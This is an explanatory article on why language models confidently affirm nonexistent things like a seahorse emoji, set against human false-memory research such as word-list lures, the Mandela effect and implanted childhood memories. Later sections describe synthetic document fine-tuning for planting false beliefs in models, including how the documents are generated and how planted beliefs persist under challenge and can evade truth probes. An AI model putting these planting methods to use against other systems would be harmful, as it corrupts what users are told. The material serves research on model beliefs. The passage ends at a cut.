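# How language models handle confident belief in entities that do not exist

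## What it means for a model to believe in something that does not exist

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes claim that a nonexistent emoji, disease, software package or historical event is real. They describe it and may build further work on it. Psychologists have long studied a similar error in people, who can confidently remember words they never heard and events that never happened.

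Unicode, the standard that fixes which emoji computers share, contains no seahorse. Yet when the news site Futurism asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, whether there is a seahorse emoji, it answered yes and printed a unicorn, according to Tangermann's Futurism article *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. Claude then labelled the unicorn as a mistake, promised a correction and printed a wave. Finally it apologised for displaying emoji unreliably and repeated that there is "definitely a seahorse emoji in the standard Unicode emoji set". ChatGPT answered the same question with a fish, a dolphin, a horse, a unicorn and a dragon. The error was common in 2025 but not universal. Google's AI Mode told Futurism that no such emoji exists, and Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*.

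We can naturally describe Claude as believing in the emoji. Here, a model believes a claim if it is disposed to assert it, presuppose it and act on it, whether or not the model has conscious experience. Some of the evidence for such a disposition comes from inside the model, so we first need some technical background.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list. Willison notes in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that the list for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models holds 128,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token a score, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If an answer opens with "yes, there is", the claim that the emoji exists is therefore already in the text before the model has produced the emoji.

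Almost all current models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored pattern for every token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the higher that token's score. If h is the final vector (usually after a rescaling step) and W is the table of stored patterns, the scores are the product Wh. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that to output "hello", the model has to build a vector close to the pattern for the "hello" token. The final comparison can only select tokens from the vocabulary, whatever the vector resembles.

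Training sets the contents of W and the layers. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage, as do many of its errors, because the procedure rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for preferred answers. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on narrower material.

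Researchers have several ways to study what happens inside a model between question and answer. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A feature is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few such directions. For example, the online catalogue Neuronpedia lists a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to mentions of emoji. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true, but the model may not use the information the probe finds. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, and seeing whether the output changes.

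The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final scoring step to the vector from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. According to Oliver's *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, early layers tend to give common or locally plausible tokens, middle layers may give partial guesses, and late layers mostly give the token that the model goes on to print.

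### Belief as a disposition

The definition above adopts one position in an older philosophical debate. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to behave in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the claim were true. Representationalists hold that believing a claim means having an inner state that stands for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws this contrast in discussing AI systems.

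There are good reasons to be wary of saying that a model "believes" something. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn about the world from a model merely because it stores information, which does not make that information a belief, any more than a printed encyclopaedia believes its entries. Beliefs are also supposed to be true, so a false one is defective as a belief, and a system that only predicts text might have no state to which that standard applies. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by introducing the term "quasi-beliefs". He attributes these to models, meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, and leaves open whether they have minds. A blog response, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that this standard is too loose, since even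 ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' sentences back into questions, could count as having quasi-desires.

The objection has force against any definition that one well-chosen reply can satisfy. It has less against a requirement that many different behaviours hang together, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for exactly that. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 questions to a model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision a, their model is

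logit Pr(a = yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are constants for each question. The positive β means that a stronger belief can only make the matching action more likely. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. With weak models they did much worse.

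None of those questions asked whether a named thing exists, so the result supports saying that models have beliefs in general, but belief in a seahorse emoji needs separate evidence. The question of whose belief it is also gets complicated, because one conversation can contain a belief that another conversation with the same model does not. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to write first.

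### Four tests

Researchers can test whether a model believes in a nonexistent entity by checking whether its output affirms that the entity exists, whether it answers questions that presuppose the entity, whether it acts as if the entity exists, and whether it represents the entity internally as real. These tests often give conflicting results.

Direct assertion is the easiest sign of belief to check. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, gave models the text "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Their score, between 0 and 1, is the share that goes to "real", averaged over several wordings. But a model can also assert things in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as historical figures,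 including Darwin, who would have accepted that light is carried by the luminiferous aether, a medium physicists have since abandoned. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each figure and read its activations with a truth probe. On a scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, false claims accepted in the figures' time rose by only 0.05, so the model could play a believer in the aether with little change in how it represented the claim. It defended such claims under challenge 14 per cent of the time.

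A model may also reject an invented name when asked directly whether it exists, but accept it when a question assumes that it does. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) compares questions such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" with questions such as "When was 'X' first introduced?", where X is an invented name. A model that supplies a date has accepted the name. In these tests, models accepted an invented name about twice as often when asked what it means as when asked whether it exists. On its own, this is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because a model may simply be going along with the user.

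A model's actions are stronger evidence of belief than its statements, provided that the task does not mention the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), then asked it to write code for a smart oven to see which temperature it would use. They also asked it for rough calculations only indirectly related to the claim, such as a bakery's oven maintenance budget. For an invented entity, the equivalent evidence would be the model writing a program that tries to load a software package nobody has published.

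The fourth test, the representationalist's, is useful because training can change what a model says without changing much else. Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to claims they had planted. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) define belief as behaving as if one believes, but in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* they also used a refined form of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the middle layers while the model works through an answer. In an unmodified Qwen3-8B, such words appeared well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false statement.

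Internal readings are not conclusive, though. Slocum and colleagues wrote system prompts to convince a model of a falsehood. These prompts often made the probe classify the falsehood as true, but the same models frequently dropped the claim as soon as someone argued with them. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probes' readings changed little when a prompt merely assigned a character, so a reading may depend on how the prompt presents the claim. The scale of the readings also varies. In an unmodified Qwen3-14B, the "real or fictional" question separated real names from made-up ones by 87 percentage points, while the truth probes of Nutter and colleagues separated them by 30.

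One model that Slocum and colleagues trained had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Whether the model believed the law therefore depends on the test used. Researchers who report that a model believes something need to specify which test it met.

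### Four kinds of nonexistent thing

How the error arose depends heavily on the model's training data, and what that data contains varies a good deal from one nonexistent thing to another.

Some names of nonexistent entities are new combinations of real name parts. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 of these by machine. For example, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". A similar procedure for events produced the "Battle for Wagner". They searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and kept only names with no match. This filter is good but imperfect. A later web search on part of the set flagged 4.6 per cent of the names as existing.

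Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but one would fit alongside its dolphin, octopus and crab. *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that both people and models may believe in it because they generalise from the sea animal emojis that do exist. She also offers a simpler explanation, that models learned the belief from people who already held it. The second explanation cannot apply to a newly invented name like "entermolecule chemistry".

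A model can be familiar with a fictional name without believing that its bearer is real. Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, appear often in training text, yet the unmodified Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation a 3 per cent chance. A model that describes Hogwarts also makes no mistake as long as it treats the school as fictional, whereas any description of entermolecule chemistry is an invention.

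Lastly, researchers can plant a belief in a nonexistent entity through training. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. A model generates thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if a chosen claim were true, and the researchers train the target model on them. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on such documents about invented entities, and the average probability it gave to the entities being real rose from 25 to 95 per cent. Planted entities are artificial, but they are the only kind for which researchers control the documents that introduced the belief.

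### The comparison with human memory

Three ideas from the psychology of memory are relevant to these errors. A false memory is a confident memory of something the person never experienced or that never existed. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they would recognise an answer they have not recalled. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot produce a word but feels that it is about to come.

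The seahorse exchange shows all three. Many people are sure they have seen the emoji. Claude said "yes" before it had any emoji to show, much as a feeling of knowing comes before recall. Its string of wrong symbols looks like a person's attempts to find a word.

A functional comparison treats such similarities as hypotheses about what each system does and when it goes wrong. For instance, if people form more false memories of items that closely resemble real ones, models should also make more false assertions about such items. The comparison does not require brains and transformers to make the error in the same way, or imply that a model feels anything while it searches. Smolin and Wilder warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by human mechanisms, even where describing them as having beliefs predicts what they do.

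Someone who remembers an emoji that does not exist may recall an occasion, such as picking it from a phone keyboard, but Claude has only the effects of its training and the text in front of it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Experimenters therefore have to vary the wording around a question before treating a model's answer as comparable to a person's memory.

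## How similarity to real things produces false memories

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott experiment in psychology produces a laboratory version of the seahorse error. People study a set of closely related words and then remember another related word that was not in the set. James Deese reported an early form of the experiment in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995.

### The word-list experiment

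The experimenter starts with a common word, such as "sleep", and collects words that people associate with it. The standard list for "sleep" is bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. The strongest associates come first, and "sleep" itself does not appear. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure. Participants hear the list and write down every word they can remember. After several lists, they take a recognition test that mixes words they heard with critical lures and unrelated words. They mark each word as old or new.

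In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, participants wrote down the critical lure 40 per cent of the time. In their second, which used more and longer lists, participants did so 55 per cent of the time. On the recognition tests, people accepted the lures about as often as words they had heard. They were also confident. On a scale from 1 (certainly new) to 4 (certainly old), participants in the first experiment rated the lures 3.3 on average, compared with 3.6 for studied words and 1.2 for unrelated words.

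In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists that psychologists had designed to produce false memories. The most effective lists misled at least 60 per cent of participants, while others misled far fewer.

"Sleep" is a real word, and the participant's mistake is to think it was on a particular list. Likewise, seahorses exist, and the mistake is to think that Unicode includes a seahorse emoji. The parallel is looser for an invented disease, because the person or model has never encountered the name before.

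### Why people remember the missing word

One explanation starts from the idea that thinking of a word partly activates the words associated with it. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, give the formula for this from ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human memory:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

Here A_i is the activation of item i, B_i is its resting level, W_j is the share of attention that goes to cue j, and S_ji is the strength of the link from j to i. The cues divide a fixed total of attention equally, so the sum depends on the average strength of the links, not on the number of cues. When the cues are the words of the sleep list, nearly all of them have a strong link to "sleep", so the activation of "sleep" rises well above its resting level even though nobody has said it.

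Psychologists call the judgment of where a memory came from source monitoring. On this account, a false memory forms when the list brings "sleep" to mind and the participant then mistakes a word they thought of for a word they heard. Even if the list strongly activates "sleep", the participant may know that they only thought of it, and then no false memory forms.

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the error by proposing that people store two separate records of an experience. A verbatim trace holds surface detail, such as the sound of a voice saying "doze", and a gist trace holds the meaning, in this case that the words were about sleeping. When the verbatim trace is weak, people judge a test word by the gist, and "sleep" fits the gist of the list better than "peace" or "blanket".

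Gist may include how things look as well as what they mean. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, ran five experiments with pictures and used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of trace contributed to people's answers. Gist traces contributed to false recognition of pictures with related meanings, as expected, but also of abstract shapes that only looked alike. This fits an earlier result, described in *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation*, that people who have studied a set of images are more likely to think they have seen a new image before if it closely resembles them.

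The two explanations differ on whether the lure has to come to mind before the test. Both predict that a lure will mislead more often if it is close to the studied items, and that a good memory of the individual items will protect against it. These shared predictions matter for the comparison with models.

### A false detail that many people share

Word lists produce false memories within minutes, but people also make similar errors about things they have seen for years. Many remember the Monopoly mascot wearing a monocle, which he has never worn. Such shared errors are popularly called the Mandela effect, after people who were sure that Nelson Mandela had died in the 1980s, although he died in 2013.

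*The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories* (Prasad and Bainbridge, 2022) reports four experiments on familiar logos and characters. In the first, 100 adults saw three versions of each of 40 images: the real one and two that the researchers had altered, for instance by adding a feature or changing a colour. For seven images, participants chose one particular altered version more often than the real one. They were confident about these choices and said they knew the images well.

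Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* describes a 2024 replication with 389 people. It confirmed all seven effects and found an eighth, for the cat in Tom and Jerry. It also corrected a statistical error that had made the original result for the character Waldo look stronger than it was. The effects vary greatly in size. The replication's test statistics imply that 274 people chose a version of the Star Wars robot C-3PO with a false detail and 85 chose the real one. The effect was weakest for the Monopoly mascot, the most famous of the eight examples, where 210 chose the false version and 168 the real one.

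The other three experiments were designed to find a cause. In one, 60 people explored the correct image by moving a mouse over a blurred copy, which recorded where they looked. Those who later chose the wrong version had inspected the image in the same way as those who chose correctly. Prasad and Bainbridge write in The Conversation that people still made the error a few minutes after seeing the right image. In another experiment, 50 people drew the images from memory, and half of them wrongly gave the Monopoly mascot a monocle, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was*.

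The remaining experiment is the most useful for thinking about language models because it measured what people were likely to have seen. Prasad and Bainbridge collected 100 images of each character or logo from the web and counted how many contained the false detail. It appeared in 28 per cent of the Waldo images and 24 per cent of the C-3PO images, which showed him with two gold legs although one is silver. People could have picked up these errors from such images. But none of the Monopoly mascot images showed a monocle, and none of the Curious George or Fruit of the Loom images contained the false detail either.

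In those cases people probably supplied the detail themselves. Prasad and Bainbridge suggest that a monocle fits the stereotype of a rich nineteenth-century capitalist. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science article suggested a more specific source, Mr Peanut, an advertising character with a monocle and a top hat. Neither idea explains why so few images had the effect. For the other 32 images in the replication, people chose the real version significantly more often than the altered ones. A plausible detail is evidently not enough to produce the effect, and Prasad and Bainbridge doubt it has a single cause.

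### The geometry of a lure

Computers can make a similar mistake without anything like a human mind. An embedding model turns text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Search systems use these models to find documents on the same subject as a query. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

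Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used the embedding model BGE-large to encode 24 published lists of 15 words each, together with their critical lures. They counted a test word as "remembered" if its similarity to the stored words passed a threshold of 0.82, chosen because no unrelated word passed at that level. Of the 24 lures, 14 passed, a rate of 0.583. They report a rate of about 0.55 for people, and did not adjust the threshold to match it.

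A lure can be much closer to each studied word than the studied words are to each other. A made-up example shows this in two dimensions, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose that a memory has stored "bed" as (0.8, 0.6) and "dream" as (0.8, −0.6), and that the lure "sleep", which was not stored, is (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two words is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For "sleep" and "bed" this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and for "sleep" and "dream" it is also 0.8. For "bed" and "dream" it is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

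The memory's response depends on what it stores. It might store each word separately and compare a test word with the nearest one, or it might store only the average of the two words, which is (0.8, 0).

| Test word (illustration) | Cosine with nearest stored word | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|
| bed (studied) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| dream (studied) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| sleep (lure) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| needle (unrelated) | 0.6 | 0.0 |

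With separate records, a threshold of 0.7 accepts "sleep", but a threshold of 0.9 rejects it and still accepts both studied words. With only the average, "sleep" gets the highest score, so any threshold that accepts "bed" must also accept "sleep". The separate records represent verbatim traces here, and the average represents gist.

In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), the same team proves a general version of the second case. Suppose that a memory scores every candidate x as w · x, where w is a fixed vector for the question being asked. If the lure c is a weighted average of the studied words, c = Σ a_i x_i, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, then

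w · c = Σ a_i (w · x_i).

The lure's score is the same weighted average of the studied words' scores, so if all of those are above the threshold, the lure's is too. This also holds when the lure is only close to such an average, provided the studied words' scores are far enough above the threshold. According to the paper, all 24 lures meet this condition.

The proof does not apply to a memory that compares each candidate with its own exact record, and the word-list test in *The Geometry of Forgetting* seems to use such a memory. Studied words had a similarity score of 1.000, as expected if each matched its own stored copy. On the sleep list, the lure scored 0.821 and unrelated words scored 0.672. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every studied word and rejected that lure, as in the left-hand column of the illustration.

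This makes the close match with human performance less impressive. The lure similarities that Ray Barman and colleagues list for four of the word lists lie between 0.819 and 0.835, so a small change in the threshold could change the result a great deal. *The Price of Meaning* reports the same rate of 0.583 for the same embedding model but gives the threshold as 0.864, which is above all four similarities. A second system, built on a different embedding model, accepted only 0.208 of the lures. The human figure of 55 per cent is also a questionable target. It measures how often people recalled the lure unprompted, but checking a word against a threshold is more like a recognition test, where people accept lures more often.

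A safer conclusion is that lures are reliably closer to the studied words than unrelated words are. Ray Barman and colleagues found that lures were accepted more often than unrelated words over a wide range of thresholds. They argue that this is a drawback of organising memory by meaning, and their follow-up gives some support. A keyword search system accepted no lures because it ignored most of what makes words related, and it agreed with the meaning-based system on only 15.5 per cent of queries.

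### Chat models with the list in the prompt

Chat models do far better than the embeddings on the same test. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models 12 word lists in an opening message, then asked in 168 further messages whether particular words had been on the lists. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt and did not let the models reason in writing before answering. The three larger models wrongly accepted about 1 per cent of the critical lures or none, compared with 70 per cent for people in a study the paper cites.

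Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 120 words from eight lists. The model recognised every studied word, including after a set of arithmetic problems, but also accepted some lures.

| Model | Lures wrongly accepted | Unrelated words wrongly accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
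| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | Cao and colleagues |

The column for unrelated words matters as much as the one for lures. Qwen2 7B accepted a third of the lures but also the same share of the unrelated words, so it accepted too many words in general. Gemma 2 9B is the clearest case of a human-like error, because it accepted a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words.

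Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect, which seems generous. The model accepted lures only six percentage points more often than unrelated words, and each run tested only eight lures, one per list. Two much smaller models in the same study, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure. Their results also complicate de Langis and colleagues' finding that larger models did better than smaller ones.

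Another weakness of these tests is that the word lists are famous, and "sleep" is the standard example in accounts of the experiment. A model trained on such accounts may reject "sleep" because it has learned that the word is a lure.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues avoids this problem by using invented labels for objects and places. GPT-4.1 studied pairs that linked each object to between 1 and 20 places, then judged whether test pairs were old or new. The false pairs combined objects and places that the model had seen, but never together. The model accepted 97 to 99 per cent of the true pairs both when each item had one partner and when it had 20, but its acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9 per cent with one partner to 52.5 per cent with 20.

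Cao and colleagues also measured how strongly the model leaned towards "old", using the logarithm of P(old)/P(new). For false pairs, the average rose from −4.7 (odds of about 110 to 1 against) to zero (even odds). The evidence for true pairs did not weaken. The more often the parts of a pair had appeared, the more familiar an unseen combination of them became to the model. A name like "Battle for Wagner" similarly combines familiar parts into something that never happened.

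People show the same tendency on a smaller scale. In one human study that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 per cent as the number of partners went from one to four.

### Why a list in the prompt is different from knowledge in the weights

The chat models probably did well because a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its prompt, including the word list. At each position, it compares a vector for the current text, called a query, with a vector for each earlier token, called a key, and draws most of its information from the closest matches. If "sleep" is on the list, the model can find an exact match. People in the original experiment heard the words only once, and they would presumably have done very well too if they could have checked the list. De Langis and colleagues accept that the comparison with human memory is flawed.

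There is some evidence that the model still represents lures (related words that were not on the studied list) as similar to the studied words, but overrides that similarity when it answers. *The Price of Meaning* reports that a chat model rejected all the lures, although its internal vectors for them were indistinguishable from those for studied words. The paper attributes the correct answers to the model checking the list.

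Such checking has limits. In a separate test with a version of Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval from the prompt was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competing items and failed almost completely with more than 200. In Cao and colleagues' pair experiment, GPT-4.1 accepted 12.7 per cent of false pairs in the first block of questions and 64.9 per cent in the last, when the prompt was much longer.

When a user asks about an emoji, the prompt usually doesn't include a list of emoji, so the model has to rely on its weights. These do not normally contain a searchable copy of its training documents. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for verbatim memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it can continue the passage word for word. Models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. A model can therefore know about hundreds of emoji without having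 a stored list it could check for the seahorse.

Knowledge in the weights also seems less reliable where there are many similar items. *The Price of Meaning* tested Qwen2.5-7B on 14,267 factual questions and grouped them by number of near neighbours. Accuracy was 100 per cent for questions with fewer than 50 neighbours, 25.7 per cent for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3 per cent for those with more than 1,000. The paper attributes this to interference between similar memories, but questions with many neighbours may also tend to be about obscure people and works, which the model would know little about anyway. The wrong answers were also about real things, so the result does not directly measure belief in nonexistent ones.

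The open-book explanation is convincing for the word-list results, but "the weights cannot be checked" is too strong as a general rule, because models memorise some texts exactly. A model that could recite the full list of animal emoji could check it for a seahorse, as long as it did so before committing to an answer.

None of these studies compared the two conditions directly. To do that, researchers could train a model on new word lists, then ask it which words were on them without showing it the lists. If the explanation is right, the model should accept the lures much more often than when the lists are in the prompt.

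### The missing member of a full category

The seahorse emoji resembles a critical lure, and the real sea-animal emoji correspond to listed words such as bed, rest and dream. The model learned this list in training but can no longer access it. If similarity drives the error, models should make it more often for items that fit a category with many real members than for items with few real neighbours. For example, they should make it more often for a sea animal that has no emoji than for a piece of laboratory equipment that has none, assuming that Unicode has fewer emoji for laboratory equipment.

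A model can't easily learn from examples that something is missing from a category. Every text that uses the dolphin emoji is evidence that the emoji exists, but ordinary text contains no corresponding evidence that there is no seahorse emoji. A model can learn this only from a complete list of emoji or a statement that the seahorse emoji is missing.

Similarity alone, though, probably predicts more false memories than actually occur. Unicode lacks many things that would fit one of its categories, and most of them have not become well-known false memories. In the visual Mandela experiments, people also rejected most of the altered images. Something else must help determine which false memories form.

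Theia Vogel gives two possible explanations for why language models believe there is a seahorse emoji. The simpler one is that they copy false claims people have written, which requires no inference about categories. The other is that they generalise for themselves from similar emoji that do exist.

A model's false belief may come from the item's similarity to real things or from people's posts in the training data. These two sources are difficult to separate because they tend to produce false beliefs about the same things. If similarity leads people to misremember a seahorse emoji, they will write about it, and their posts will push models towards an error the models were already likely to make. We therefore can't tell which source a model's false belief came from just by finding that people share it.

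Researchers could adapt Prasad and Bainbridge's count of web images by searching a model's training text for claims that a given item exists. If they found none and the model still said the item exists, copying could not be the explanation, just as faulty pictures are unlikely to explain the monocle. Jung and Gonen's invented names come close to meeting this condition, since their filter makes copying very unlikely. But a model that accepts such a name may only be going along with the question, and "entermolecule chemistry" does not fill a gap in a familiar set the way a seahorse would.

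For the seahorse emoji, a search of the training text would probably find both false memories and corrections of them, so counting them would not show whether a model's belief comes from those memories or from generalisation. A better experiment would control the training text. Researchers could invent a category, train a model on documents about all but one of its natural members, and then ask the model about the missing one. Any belief in it would have to come from generalisation. They could then add a few documents in which people claim to remember the missing member, and measure how much the belief grows.

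## How documents and other speakers plant belief in invented things

When a false belief arises by accident, researchers struggle to tell whether similarity or copying produced it, but they can avoid this problem by planting the belief themselves. Psychologists have done this since the 1990s by telling people invented stories about their own childhoods. AI researchers do it by training a model on documents that assert a falsehood, or by placing the model among other speakers who insist on one.

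### Planting a childhood memory

*Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes a 1995 study in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell sent 24 people a booklet of four stories from their early childhood. A relative of each participant had supplied three true stories. The researchers wrote the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and an elderly woman found them crying. They included real details from the relative, such as where the family shopped, and confirmed with the relative that the event had never happened. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story, then gave two interviews. By the second, about 25 per cent partly or fully remembered getting lost, according to *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*.

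Later experiments varied the false event. The review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* lists one in which 15 per cent of participants formed a memory of being lost in a mall, but none formed a memory of receiving an enema. In another, 22 per cent accepted a plausible religious event and 6 per cent an implausible one. Picturing the event also increased the share of participants with some false recollection, from 12 per cent among those who only thought about it to 36 per cent among those who pictured it.

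These rates depend partly on what each team counts as a memory. Scoboria and colleagues (2017), in *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies*, scored 423 reports by a single standard and classified about 30 per cent as false memories. The rate reached 46.1 per cent when the suggestion included personal details, the procedure asked people to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. Even under these conditions, about half of the participants did not form a false memory, and *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) concludes that completely false memories are not easy to implant.

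### From one claim to thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning also starts with a story. Slocum and colleagues write a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description has to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

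A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar procedure and vary the documents further. Some documents state the claim outright, while others take it for granted or mention it in passing. A final edit removes hedging and any reference to the truth.

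The researchers train the target model on these documents exactly as in pre-training, by adjusting its weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −E Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t in a document and E is the average over documents. The quantity falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, whether or not the document is true. A model that expects cakes to bake at 450 °F will simply predict these documents better than one that expects 350 °F.

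Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a compact set of changes added to those weights. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the planted claim when answering unrelated questions.

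Slocum and colleagues found that a model applied the claim less widely when they trained it on paraphrases of the original description instead of on varied documents.

### How deep a planted belief goes

To measure what they call belief depth, Slocum and colleagues ask whether a model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it keeps the claim under challenge, and whether its activations represent the claim in the way they represent true ones. They planted 24 false claims in four groups:

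| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

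On the first measure, trained models generally used the claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them, though less reliably for the egregious claims. Models that had only read a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) did about as well.

Trained models held on to false beliefs under challenge much better than prompted ones. Their belief fell only slightly when the researchers told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns, the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

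Extra time to reason hardly changed the planted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues had a trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, including about whether its knowledge was reliable. In the baking example, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350 °F is common advice, but it still chose 450 °F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it reached early in its reasoning.

For the third measure, ordinary truth probes classified most planted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not planted, then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the last. The probe correctly classified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed every event dated after the training data and three of the five false versions of earlier events.

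A probe that can pick out a planted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected their style.

Plausibility thus affects models much as it affected people in the mall experiments. Belief in an invented company should be easy to plant because, as with the first group in the table, no earlier training text contradicts it. The problem is the effect on the model's beliefs about other names.

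### Reality drift

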